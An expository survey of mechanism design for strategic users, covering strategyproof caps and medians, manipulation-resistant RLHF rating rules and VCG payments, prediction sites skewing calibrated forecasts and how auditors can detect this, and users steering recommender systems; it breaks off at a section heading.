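Economists who study mechanism design ask what a system can achieve by committing, before it receives any reports, to a rule for how reports determine the outcome. The designer works out how self-interested users would respond to each possible rule, then chooses and announces the one with the best results. A rule is strategyproof if no user can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

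The language-learning app illustrates the value of commitment. Suppose students' levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the goal gap is 0.05, and the app commits to letting each student choose her own difficulty up to a cap of 0.95. A student at 0.30 chooses 0.35, while a student at 0.97 would prefer 1.02 but has to choose 0.95.

| Arrangement | App's expected loss | Student's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
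| The app ignores reports | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |
| Three answers, no commitment | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |
| Free choice up to 0.95 | 0.0023 | 0.0003 |

No student is worse off with the cap than with the three answers. But the arrangement works only if the designers can't go back on it. If students expected the designers to subtract 0.05 from their choices, they would ask for more, and their requests would be cheap talk again.

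The app could also ask students for their level, add 0.05 to the answer and apply the cap. Each student then does best by reporting her true level, because the app already makes the adjustment she would have lied to get.

### Where to put the cap

Let c be the cap and b the goal gap. Students with levels below c − b get exactly what they want, which costs the app b² each, and the rest all choose c. The app's expected loss is therefore

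(c − b)b² + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

The slope of this expression is b² − (1 − c)², so the loss is lowest at c = 1 − b. The students who choose the cap then have levels between 1 − 2b and 1. Their average is 1 − b, which is what the app would have chosen for them anyway. The loss is then b² − (4/3)b³. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) takes this formula from earlier work on delegation by Holmström and others.

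Delegation stops helping the app when the gap b reaches 0.5. Every student then chooses the cap, which is also 0.5, so the app learns nothing from her choice. Cheap talk already fails at a gap of 0.25, where the cap still halves the app's loss.

The best cap depends on how levels are distributed, because it must equal the average level of the students who choose it. If the number of students fell steadily to zero at the highest level, the best cap would be 0.90. A designer who doesn't know the distribution can draw the cap at random. *Random Cap* (2026) proves that a random cap gives the best worst-case result among all randomised rules that keep reports honest. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) also uses random caps.

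A designer may also be unsure how far users' goals differ from the system's. Jain and Roy find that what is most useful to learn about this gap depends on whether the designer commits to rules in advance. Without commitment, it is most useful to learn that there is no gap, because users will then tell the whole truth. With commitment, it is more useful to learn that the gap is large, because the designer then knows when to take the choice away from users.

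In some models, users may not gain from delegation. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) considers a proposer who needs an opponent's consent. Every type of opponent does at least as well as under cheap talk if the proposer's best menu is a range of options, but some types may do worse if another menu is best.

### Several users, one outcome

Now suppose five students share one class, and their ideal difficulties are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. If the app uses the average of their reports, honest reports give a difficulty of 0.5. The student whose ideal is 0.6 can raise this to 0.58 by reporting 1.0. If everyone exaggerates as far as it helps them, three students report 0, two report 1, and the class gets 0.4.

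The median of the honest reports is also 0.4, but no student can gain by misreporting. The student at 0.6 leaves the median unchanged if she reports any number above 0.4, and moves it further from her ideal if she reports a lower one. This works for all single-peaked preferences, meaning that a user likes an outcome less the further it moves from her ideal in either direction, and the app doesn't need to know how strongly she feels.

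Whether the median is less accurate than the mean depends on the measure. The squared distances from the five ideals add up to 0.45 for the median and 0.40 for the mean. The plain distances add up to 1.1 for the median and 1.2 for the mean, and no outcome has a lower total than the median.

Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that every strategyproof rule that chooses one number and treats users alike takes the median of their reports and some fixed values, called phantoms. Adding two phantoms at 0, for example, would lower the class's difficulty to 0.3. The cap is a rule of this kind for a single student, since it chooses the median of her ideal and phantoms at 0 and 0.95.

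If users must agree on several numbers, the system can take the median of each one separately. Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, proves that this is the best strategyproof rule that treats users alike. It keeps the total distance from users' ideals to at most about 1.55 times the minimum, however many users and numbers there are. With four users and at least three numbers, counting one user's report twice lowers the worst-case ratio from at least 1.49 to 1.41, but the advantage of unequal treatment disappears as the group grows.

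### Fitting a line to strategic reports

The fashion chain Zara predicts demand partly from what its store managers report. Popular items are scarce, and there is ample evidence that many managers have misreported what they need. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) takes this example from Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, who asked how to fit a formula to such reports. In the paper's model, the system knows each store's features, such as its size, but only the manager knows its true demand. Each manager wants the prediction for her store to be as close to that demand as possible.

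Suppose three stores have sizes 1, 2 and 3, and the company fits a straight line to the numbers of coats they request.

| Store size | Coats needed | Least squares | Least absolute deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| 3 | 40 | 35 | 40 |

Ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors, gives the largest store 35 coats. Its manager can get the 40 she needs by requesting 46. Least absolute deviations minimises the sum of absolute errors, as the median does for a single number. It gives the middle store 15 coats too many, but the manager there can't fix this by requesting fewer, because the fitted line doesn't move when a report stays on the same side of it. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia proved that this method is strategyproof in general, given a suitable way of breaking ties.

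In this example, the squared errors add up to 150 for least squares and 225 for least absolute deviations. Chen and colleagues prove that with four or more users, no strategyproof method can guarantee less than twice the least-squares total. In their proof, all the stores but one need nothing. Least squares sets the remaining store's prediction halfway between zero and its manager's report, so she can gain by exaggerating. A strategyproof method must either match her report or stop responding to it, and in the worst case either choice doubles the squared error. The known guarantee for least absolute deviations is much weaker, since with n users its squared error can be as much as n times the minimum.

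A line-fitting method based on medians can still reward users for lying. Chen and colleagues found counterexamples to an earlier claim that a broad family of these methods was strategyproof, meaning that no user could gain by misreporting. In one, a user whose true value is 3 gets a better prediction by reporting 1.8. They proved that a narrower family is strategyproof and extended it to any number of features.

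### Raters who want to steer a language model

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward function that predicts their choices, then trains the model to give answers with high rewards. Raters who disagree about how the model should behave have a reason to misreport their preferences.

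*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters and two possible answers. The first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about politeness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on politeness. A method that estimates each rater's reward function and maximises the total should choose A, which is worth 1 in total against 0.75 for B. But if the first rater pretends to dislike politeness as much as she likes brevity, A's apparent total falls to 0.5, below B's 0.75. The method then chooses B, which raises her reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the other rater's from 0.5 to 0.

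In a more extreme example, one rater slightly prefers an answer that has a lot of a feature no rater values, including her. She claims to care intensely about that feature, so the method picks that answer, and the total reward falls almost to zero. She can do this because the method lets one rater claim a preference as strong as everyone else's combined.

Every strategyproof method loses a lot of reward in some cases. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any such method's worst-case total reward is at most 1/k of the best possible. Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others, and an eleventh answer is worth nearly 1 to everyone. The eleventh has the highest total, nearly 10. But a classic voting theorem implies that a strategyproof method that allows any preferences can only follow one rater, choose between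 two fixed answers, or pick one of these procedures at random. Following any one rater gives a total of about 1.

Their own method avoids this result by assuming that the model can adjust each feature of its answers independently. The method estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature, then takes each feature's median weight. If the median weight on politeness is positive, the model should be as polite as possible, and if it is negative, as impolite as possible. A rater who likes politeness therefore gains nothing by exaggerating that preference.

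The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimated weights can change the sign of a median. With d features and n comparisons per rater, a rater's gain from lying is at most proportional to √(d/n), and also depends on how well her comparisons cover the ways the model could behave. With k raters, the bound on the lost reward has one term, √(d/k), that shrinks as k grows and another, k√(d/n), that increases. To keep the second term constant when the number of raters doubles, each rater must make four times as many comparisons.

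The first term shrinks only if the median weight approaches the mean as raters are added. That assumption is reasonable when opinions are spread symmetrically. But if a minority cares intensely about a feature and the majority is mildly against it, the median does not reflect the minority's preference, however many raters take part.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that decide each question by a vote. One such rule picks a rater at random for each question and gives the answer she would choose. A single model can reproduce this rule's average effects. The rule is strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting her preference, because her report matters only when she is picked, and the rule then gives the answer she named.

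Ordinary RLHF, which pools all the comparisons, comes close to this rule if raters always choose the answer they prefer. If they sometimes choose the answer they like less when their preference is weak, a rater gains by choosing as if her preferences were stronger than they are. Pooling still limits her influence to her share of the comparisons, so she can't overwhelm the others as in the extreme example above.

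This result applies to a model that varies its answers in proportion to the votes. A developer may instead want the model to always give the answer with the highest reward. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), pooled training implicitly ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule in which an option earns points for each option a voter ranks below it. Raters can manipulate that ranking by putting their favourite's strongest rival last.

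Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied the random-rater rule to people's choices about kidney allocation, food distribution, trolley problems and language-model answers. In theory, the rule can lose almost all the achievable benefit when a small group has strong preferences and the majority weakly prefers the opposite. This pattern didn't arise in any of the four datasets, and the losses were limited. But some of the 2,387 people who rated language-model answers would have been better off with a model that answered at random.

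### Paying for influence

Payments can make honesty worthwhile and still let the system account for how strongly people feel. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, the system chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value, and each participant pays an amount equal to the loss her presence causes the others.

In the example with two raters, suppose that rewards are in dollars. If the first rater is honest, the system chooses answer A, as it would have for the second rater alone. She therefore pays nothing and keeps her benefit of $0.50. If she lies, the system chooses B. Her benefit rises to $0.75, but she pays the $0.50 that the second rater loses, which leaves her with $0.25.

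In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapt this rule for groups that share one language model, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its reward function and its number of members. The standard VCG rule doesn't directly apply, because training also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. Their version includes this penalty when calculating how much worse off each group's presence makes the others. Groups then gain nothing by exaggerating their preferences or size, and an honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it.

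Errors in measuring preferences weaken the guarantee only slightly. If each measured reward is within 0.01 of the reported one, a group of five can gain at most 0.10 by misreporting its preferences. The extra computation is a bigger problem, because the rule requires another training run for each group, with that group left out. The developer can stop these runs early, which keeps truthful reporting optimal but may make some payments negative. It can also estimate the payments from models saved during the main run, but then the guarantee is no longer exact.

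The researchers tested the rule on versions of Llama-2 7B, with one group that valued harmless answers and another that valued humour. Without payments, a group gained by overstating its size or exaggerating its preferences, but honesty was best in every setting once payments were added. The experiment covered only these two kinds of lie, and the groups were simulated.

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) extends the approach to users who compare options instead of giving exact values. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that payments are often impractical. Charging chatbot users for rating answers would be hard, for example, though a company can bill its departments for a shared model.

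### Evidence that users can hide but not invent

Users can sometimes tell only certain lies. A loan applicant can leave out a bank statement but may be unable to forge one. Green and Laffont introduced this idea, called partial verification, into mechanism design in 1986.

Suppose each student on the language app has a certificate for every level she has passed. She can hide certificates but can't invent them. If the app matches her lessons to the highest level she proves, she will show her best certificate, because hiding it would only get her easier lessons. The app learns her exact level even if she wants lessons 0.3 harder, a gap at which cheap talk conveys no information. This fails if she wants easier lessons, because she would then hide her best certificates.

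Such limits on lying can replace payments. *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (2018) studies the least verification that makes a rule truthful without payments, such as preventing bidders from overstating what an item is worth to them. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) suggests that such limits may explain why organisations often select projects by a simple cutoff. The idea also applies to AI agents because, as *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) points out, an agent may conceal a capability but can't demonstrate one it lacks.

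A strategyproof rule isn't always the most accurate one. Suppose applicants can repay a loan if they earn at least $40,000, and anyone can overstate her income by up to 10% without detection. As before, the lender can avoid all mistakes with a stricter threshold, a stated income of $44,000, but applicants who earn between $40,000 and $44,000 then have to lie to get the loan. No rule that keeps everyone honest is as accurate. If the lender accepted an honest $40,000, someone who earned $39,000 would claim $40,000 unless the lender also accepted her true income. The same would then apply to someone who earned $38,000, and so on down the scale.

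*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) gives the general condition under which the system loses nothing by using only truthful rules. The condition is that any user who can pass for a second type of user can also pass for any type the second can. This holds for hidden evidence, because hiding one document and then another is the same as hiding both. It fails for the loan applicants, because two overstatements of 10% together exceed the limit. When the condition fails, finding the best rule is NP-hard, even with only two outcomes.

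### When the assumptions fail

All these rules assume something about what users want. The median requires single-peaked preferences, and a student who likes either very easy or very hard lessons but nothing in between might gain by lying. Some assumption is unavoidable, because the theorem on voting leaves almost no useful rules for arbitrary preferences. For language models, the usual assumption is that a rater's reward is a weighted sum of features. Wojtowicz and colleagues say the developer can add features to capture more complicated preferences, but concede that their guarantees depend on how well the features capture what raters want.

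Raters may also have no stable preference to report, in which case a strategyproof rule removes the incentive to lie but can't make their arbitrary answers informative. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters from training data and found that the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

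Users may collude even when none of them can gain alone. Taking the median of a single reported number and fitting by least absolute deviations both withstand collusion, because colluding users can't misreport to help one member without hurting another. VCG payments don't withstand it. Suppose one group values option X at 10 and two other groups value option Y at 1 each. If both of the others claim 20, the system chooses Y, and neither pays anything because the other's false report would have been enough for Y to win.

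A user with several accounts can manipulate the median too. If the student at 0.6 adds two fake students who also report 0.6, the median of the seven reports is 0.6. Least absolute deviations has the same weakness. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia designed other methods for users who control several data points, but the system must know which points belong to whom, which is difficult when users are anonymous. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes judging anonymous users' ratings by whether those users prefer the better of two models of known quality. This can identify careless raters, but if a careful rater had several accounts, all of them would pass.

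The usual reply to concerns about lost accuracy is that the worst cases are rare, and the four datasets of Wojtowicz and colleagues support this. A designer can also accept a small incentive to lie. Sun and colleagues argue that groups will report honestly if the effort of finding the best lie outweighs what they could gain from it.

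## How far can a system skew its predictions while users still rely on them?

Strategyproof rules give users a reason to be honest with a system. When a system makes predictions for users, as Credit Karma did, it also matters whether the system skews them. A user usually can't see how a site calculated a 70% chance of approval, but she or an auditor can check whether the site's predictions are calibrated.

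### Why calibrated predictions are safe to follow

Suppose a user gains 1 if she applies for a credit card and gets it, loses 1 if the lender rejects her, and gains nothing if she doesn't apply. She therefore applies when the predicted chance of approval is at least 50%. If the predictions are calibrated, 70% of the offers with a 70% prediction lead to approval, so applying for them earns her 0.4 on average. The same reasoning applies to every other predicted chance, so she can't find a prediction she should have responded to differently.

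Swap regret measures how much more a user could have earned by replacing one action with another every time she took it, for example by skipping every offer she applied for. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues explain in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) that predictions are calibrated if and only if nobody who follows them has any swap regret, whatever her payoffs. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a user's average swap regret is at most twice the average gap between predicted and true frequencies, so small errors do limited damage.

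A calibrated forecaster can therefore serve many users without knowing what they want. But calibration is hard to achieve when outcomes may follow any pattern. Over T rounds, the total calibration error of the best known methods grows almost as fast as T^(2/3), and no method can reach √T. A learner that knows one user's payoffs can keep that user's swap regret to about √T.

Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, closed this gap by requiring less than calibration. A user who applies when the prediction is 50% or more only needs those predictions to be right on average, and likewise the predictions below 50%. Every user divides the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals, one for each action, so the forecaster only has to be right on average over each possible interval. This limits every user's swap regret to about √T.

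If a forecast has two numbers, such as the travel times on two roads, the possible forecasts form a square, which divides into polygons according to which action is best for the user. Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues cut these polygons into triangles in *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026) and make the forecasts right on average over every possible triangle. For a user with k actions, swap regret then grows roughly as √(kT), compared with kT^(5/8) for Roth and Shi's method. *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (2025) extends such guarantees to users who also face constraints over the whole period.

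### What calibration leaves out

Regret compares different ways of using the predictions a user received, so it doesn't measure how much the user would gain from better predictions. If 30 of every 100 card offers would lead to approval, a site that predicts 30% for all of them is perfectly calibrated but gives the user no help in choosing among them.

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed how a well-informed party can exploit this freedom. In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He must report whatever his investigation finds, but he can choose how to investigate. His best investigation incriminates all the guilty defendants and three sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge knows why he chose it, but half of the defendants it incriminates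 are guilty, so she convicts all of those incriminated, or 60% of all defendants.

A card site that gains from every application can do the same. Suppose it knows which 30 of 100 offers would lead to approval.

| Site's policy | Predictions for 100 offers | Offers the user applies for | User's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 100% for 30, 0% for 70 | 30% | 0.3 |
| Calibrated but blurred | 50% for 60, 0% for 40 | 60% | 0 |
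| Average gap of 0.05 allowed | 50% for 70, 0% for 30 | 70% | −0.1 |

In the second row, the site mixes the 30 good offers with 30 bad ones. It can't add more, because calibrated predictions must average 30%, the overall approval rate. The user has no swap regret, but she does no better than if she had never visited the site. If she applied only when she strictly preferred to, the site could predict 51% instead and still get about 59 applications.

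A site that cares somewhat about its users may behave as badly as one that doesn't care at all. Suppose it gains 1 from each application but loses c from each rejection, perhaps because disappointed users leave. If c is below 1, the site still gains from a rejected application, so it blurs its predictions as much as if c were 0. If c is above 1, it gives full information. Kamenica and Gentzkow also found cases where closer alignment makes the informed party reveal less.

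The prosecutor's strategy works because he commits to an investigation before he knows the result. Without commitment, his statements would be cheap talk. A calibration test can partly replace commitment, since the user needs to know only that past events occurred at the rates the system predicted. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies an expert whose forecasts must pass such a test. It shows that if events follow a stable random process, finding her best strategy reduces to a persuasion problem like the prosecutor's.

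The system doesn't need to know the true chance in every case either. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns from past data which predictor serves the system best. It requires the predictions to be approximately right on average over the cases in which a user takes each action, which keeps her swap regret low. In the paper's examples, which are benign, a government agency might use forecasts of growing conditions to encourage farmers to plant a variety of crops, and an electricity company might use forecasts of grid strain to encourage people to save energy.

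### Spending a calibration budget

Real predictors are never perfectly calibrated, so users have to tolerate some error. The calibration budget τ is the largest average gap allowed between predicted and true frequencies. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) work out how a system should use this budget if users follow its predictions as long as it stays within the limit. These predictions don't affect the event being predicted, unlike the forecast of a bank run.

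The last row of the table shows the card site's best use of a budget of 0.05. The site predicts a 50% chance of approval for 70 of every 100 offers, but only 30 of those 70, about 43%, lead to approval. This 7-percentage-point gap applies to 70% of the offers, so it averages 5 points over all of them. Each additional 0.01 of budget brings two more applications per 100 offers and lowers the user's average payoff by 0.02. When the budget τ reaches 0.2, the user applies for every offer and loses 0.4 on average.

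A site with less foresight adds the offers with the highest chances first. Suppose it knows only that 20 offers have an 80% chance, 40 have a 30% chance and 40 have a 5% chance. With no budget, it can predict 50% for the 20 offers at 80% and for 30 of the offers at 30%, because these 50 offers average 50%. A budget of 0.05 lets it add the other ten offers at 30% and about seven from the 5% group.

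Feng and Tang prove that when a system's gain depends only on the prediction it shows, some optimal predictor overstates the chance when its predictions are high, understates it when they are low, and is exact in between. Both errors make predictions too extreme, such as 95% for a 90% risk or 5% for a 10% risk, although Feng and Tang call the low predictions "under-confident". The card site skews only its high predictions because lower ones bring it no applications. A news site that attracts more readers with near-certain forecasts in either direction might skew both its high and low predictions.

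This shape arises because overstating low chances while understating higher ones wastes budget. Suppose a system predicts 50% for 100 cases with a true frequency of 40%, and 70% for another 100 with a true frequency of 80%. If it moves 25 cases from each group to the other, the true frequencies become 50% and 70%, which match the predictions exactly. Users see each prediction as often as before, so the system gains just as much and can use the saved budget elsewhere.

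The system spends its budget at the ends of the scale, where a small skew benefits it most. If it gained more from a middle prediction than from a mix of a lower and a higher one, it could merge cases from both sides into the middle prediction without using any budget. Once it has made all such mergers, the gain from moving a prediction outwards is largest near the ends.

A system can efficiently compute its best predictor if the budget limits either the average gap or the largest gap, even when the system's gain also depends on the case and the outcome. For other standard measures, such as the root-mean-square gap, Feng and Tang give an efficient algorithm that gets as close to the best result as desired. The choice of measure affects users. If no gap could exceed 0.05, the card site would get about 67 applications instead of 70, and the user would lose 0.07 instead of 0.1.

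Feng and Tang also find that a larger budget can help users. Suppose half of all offers have a 70% chance of approval and half have a 30% chance. The user can apply for a basic card, gaining 2 if approved and losing 2 if not, or a premium card, gaining 3 if approved and losing 5 if not. The basic card is worth applying for once the chance of approval reaches 50%, and the premium card becomes the better choice at 75%. The site earns 1 from a basic application and 3 from a premium one.

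With no budget, the site can't predict 75% for anything, so it predicts 50% for every offer. The user always applies for the basic card and earns 0 on average. With a budget of 0.025, the site predicts 75% for the better half of offers and an honest 30% for the rest. She applies for the premium card on the better half and skips the rest, earning 0.3 on average. She would have earned 0.4 if every prediction had been honest.

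### Does this explain overconfident neural networks?

Feng and Tang suggest that their result may explain why neural networks are often miscalibrated. They cite a 2017 study by Guo and colleagues, in which an image classifier was overconfident, and a 2018 study by Kuleshov and colleagues, in which networks' predictions were too low at one end of the scale and too high at the other. In this explanation, the loss that a network minimises in training corresponds to the system's gain.

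The resemblance is weak evidence for this explanation. The theorem assumes that the system's gain depends only on the prediction, while a training loss compares the prediction with the outcome. Feng and Tang acknowledge this difference and conjecture that the result extends to more complex cases. But the usual training losses are proper, so skewing predictions away from the true frequency doesn't lower a network's expected loss.

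Overfitting is a simpler explanation for predictions that are too extreme. Once a network classifies its training examples correctly, it can lower its training loss further by pushing its predictions towards 0 and 1, even if this makes them less accurate on new cases. So overly extreme predictions alone don't show that a company has skewed them for profit.

### Choosing which true facts to show

A system can also mislead users by choosing which true facts to show them, as a hotel booking site can when it selects photographs. *Strategic Representation* (Nair, Ghalme and colleagues, 2022) models this as strategic classification with the roles reversed. The user commits to a rule for choosing hotels, and the site then shows her the true facts about each hotel that are most likely to make her book.

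Suppose the site shows one fact per hotel, and the user wants a sea view without traffic noise. Of the hotels, 98% have both the view and the noise, 1% have only the view, and 1% have only the noise. A naive user treats the displayed fact as a full description, so she books whenever the site shows a sea view. If the site shows the view for every hotel that has one, she makes the right decision for only 2% of hotels, whereas she would be right for 99% if she rejected every hotel.

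Learning can't improve on that here, because the site can't show anything about a quiet hotel that it couldn't also show about a noisy one. Learning helps when good hotels have a combination of features that bad ones lack. If a user wants a balcony and a sea view, she can refuse to book unless the site shows her both. The site benefits from the booking, so it will show both whenever the hotel has them, and if it doesn't, she can safely conclude that the hotel doesn't have both. The conflict of interest does her no harm as long as the site has room to show two facts.

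Nair and colleagues' algorithm finds such rules from hotels the user already knows. It lists every combination of k facts found in hotels she liked, discards any also found in a hotel she disliked, and accepts a new hotel if the site shows one of the remaining combinations. If some rule of this kind is always right, the algorithm makes no mistakes on the past hotels, and its error on new ones shrinks as she gains experience. Larger values of k allow more complicated tastes but require more data and computation. For example, a hotel with 30 features has 435 pairs of features and 4,060 triples.

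The site can limit what users learn by showing fewer facts. If it displays at most three, no user can insist on seeing four. Nair and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a lower maximum benefits the site, even though it leaves the site fewer ways to present each hotel. Users with simple tastes lose less from this limit than those whose choice depends on many features at once.

### What should an auditor check?

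Even calibration is difficult to measure from a sample. If a site makes predictions such as 52.31% and 47.86%, each exact value may occur only once. Each prediction is then compared with a single outcome, 0 or 1, so it looks badly wrong even if the site is perfectly calibrated. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure can both guarantee low swap regret for users who respond to the exact predictions and be reliably estimated from a sample.

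One solution is for both the auditor and the users to round the predictions. With T outcomes, the best number of rounded values is about T^(1/3), which makes the measurement error proportional to 1/T^(1/3). Ignoring constant factors, this is 0.1 for 1,000 outcomes and 0.01 for a million, so an auditor enforcing a budget of 0.05 needs a lot of data. Bairaktari and colleagues propose a measure with a smaller error, which also assumes that users don't rely too heavily on a prediction's last digits.

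The auditor should also look separately at the predictions that lead users to act. The card site's average gap was 5 points, but it overstated the chance by 7 points for the offers it encouraged. Another warning sign is a large number of predictions at or just above the level at which users act. It also helps to check different groups of users separately, because a site could overstate one group's chances and understate another's so that the errors cancel.

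A site can pass most of these checks if it makes its predictions less informative but keeps them calibrated. Its many predictions of 50% would look suspicious, but a site that knew nothing more about those offers could honestly make the same predictions. A measure of accuracy such as the Brier loss would distinguish the less informative site from one that gives full information, but it can be misleading in other comparisons.

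| Predictions for 100 offers | Average calibration gap | Brier loss | User's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for 30, 0% for 70 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 30% for all | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 50% for 60, 0% for 40 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 50% for 70, 0% for 30 | 0.05 | 0.175 | −0.1 |

The skewed predictor in the last row has a lower Brier loss than a constant prediction of 30%, but users do worse with it. It correctly identifies 30 bad offers, which improves its accuracy, but users would have skipped those offers anyway. An auditor therefore has to estimate what users gain or lose by following the predictions, under several plausible assumptions about their payoffs.

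To find out whether a site is withholding information, the auditor needs access to the data behind its predictions. She can train a separate model to tell which of the offers with a 50% prediction will lead to approval. If the model succeeds, the site could have given users better predictions, and the difference in their payoffs is how much they lose from the blurring. For a hotel site, she would need all the photographs, including those that users never saw.

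## What does it take for users to steer a recommender system?

Users can influence a recommender system because it learns what to show from what they click, skip, rate and watch. For example, a listener might skip a song she likes because she doesn't want a week of similar ones.

### Evidence that users try

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, ran a randomised trial with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657, who each listened for two five-minute sessions. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half believed the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each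 song, and gave the rest no new information. The player in fact chose every song at random, so differences in behaviour couldn't come from differences in the recommendations.

Participants who heard about likes and dislikes used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who heard about listening time. That is a ratio of 1.8, although the paper's abstract reports 1.9. The group with no new information fell roughly in the middle, which suggests that people already assumed the algorithm gave likes some weight. Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have sacrificed some listening pleasure to give the algorithm more feedback.

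Participants in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want, and "the algorithm pays attention to likes" may sound like a request to use them. Cen and colleagues reply that the group told about listening time used likes less than the uninformed group, although its instructions didn't mention likes. People who expected recommendations also used controls such as pause and rewind more, though the instructions never mentioned those controls. Each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, which made it hard to guess what the researchers were comparing. These replies are more convincing for the effect of expecting recommendations than for the full gap between 11.7 and 6.4, since the instructions could have prompted some of those extra ratings.

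In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described steering recommendations in daily life. One had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, in order to hear more punk. Others used private browsing or kept several accounts. The 47% is a rough estimate, because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the written answers in ten sessions, and the results varied widely between them.

The trial measured average effects, so it doesn't show how many people steer. It also gave participants information about the algorithm that real platforms rarely provide. Because the songs were random, it couldn't test whether steering leads to better recommendations. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that users will mostly behave non-strategically, since they rarely consider how the whole system will eventually respond. This is compatible with the trial's results, because giving an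 extra thumbs-up takes much less thought than planning the next few months of recommendations.

### Exaggerating to be recognised

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports a survey of 100 American TikTok users, which found that about 60% deliberately tried to influence their feeds. One respondent watched videos from the "correct" category to the end even when they were uninteresting, and skipped videos from the "wrong" ones. The paper's model explains why people might do this even when the platform's goals match theirs exactly.

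Suppose a video app shows each new user one video before deciding what to recommend. The video is equally likely to be about football, cats or knitting. Most users like football and cats, while a minority like knitting and cats. Watching an enjoyable video is worth 1 to a user, watching a dull one is worth -1, and good recommendations later are worth 2.

If a knitter watches a cat video, the app classifies her as a football fan, so she skips it, giving up a payoff of 1 now to gain 2 later. If the app shows her a dull knitting video, she watches it for the same reason. Football fans can watch what they like. Haupt and colleagues find the same pattern in an equilibrium of their model, where minority users avoid mainstream content they would enjoy and watch everything associated with their own group.

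Knitters who exaggerate also put other knitters at a disadvantage, because once most knitters watch even dull knitting videos, anyone who skips one looks more like a football fan. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups, a member of a group that exaggerates would do at least as well if the other members stopped exaggerating.

One proposed remedy is for the platform to ignore mainstream content when it learns about users, and to tell them so. The knitter could then enjoy cat videos, but the app would learn nothing from them. In this example, whenever her first video was about cats, she would gain 1 and lose 2. Leaving cat videos out of the trial period would work better for her, since the app can learn which group a user belongs to from football and knitting videos. However, football fans would then start with fewer videos they like. The platform can also assume that the minority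 is larger than its data suggest, at the risk of showing knitting to more football fans.

### When steering misleads the platform

A platform that sorts users into too few types can benefit when they steer it. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) considers a platform that recognises only horror fans, comedy fans and people who click on anything. Suppose a user likes 80% of horror films and 20% of comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the platform classes her as someone who clicks on anything and shows her an equal mix, so she clicks on 50% of its recommendations. If she ignores all the comedies, the platform shows her horror 99% of the time and she clicks on 79%, so both she and the platform gain.

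Users can steer a platform even if their interests don't completely match its own. Cen and colleagues prove that steering never hurts the platform if a click is worth the same amount to the user and the platform, except that a click on something the user dislikes counts as a loss for her. The platform must also keep the same algorithm.

A platform's data on how users behave under its current algorithm can mislead it about how they would behave under a new one. Suppose a horror fan also likes some comedies, but her record doesn't show it. A platform that planned to show fewer violent films would predict fewer clicks from her, but under the new algorithm she might start clicking on comedies and ignore horror. Cen and colleagues construct cases in which a platform relying on its data would predict a loss from a change that would actually benefit it. The error can be large even if the two algorithms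 are almost identical and the platform can model any pattern of clicks.

Adding more user types can also backfire. The horror fan ignores comedies, and the platform misreads this in a way that benefits her. If the platform adds a type that fits her altered behaviour better but comes with a worse feed, she has to move further from what she would naturally click on, so it may lose clicks.

Haghtalab and colleagues proposed slower learning as a remedy for patient users, but it is unlikely to solve this problem. Cen and colleagues assume that users care about the feed they eventually get, however long it takes. They recommend reducing the need to steer, for example by letting users choose between a personalised feed and a chronological one.

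### When users can't stop watching

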